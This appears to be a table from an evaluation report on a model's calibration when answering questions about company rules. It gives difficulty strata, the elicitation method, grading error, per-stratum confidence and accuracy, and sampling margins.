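| Difficulty | "Hard" means that the answer depends on two or more company rules. Staff sorted the questions before any model saw them. Hard questions are 20% of the total in use. |
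| Elicitation | Stated probability that the answer is correct, requested after the answer in a separate copy of the conversation, with the full prompt, model version and settings |
| Grading error | A second person regraded 100 answers and changed 3 grades |
| Results by stratum | Hard: confidence 75%, accuracy 50%, overconfidence +25 points. Easy: confidence 85%, accuracy 92%, overconfidence −7 points. Reweighted to match use: −0.6 points. ECE, Brier score and AUROC for each stratum. |
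| Uncertainty | 95% margins from sampling alone: ±7 points for hard questions, ±4 for easy ones and ±3 for the reweighted figure. Grading errors and changes in customers' questions could add to these. |
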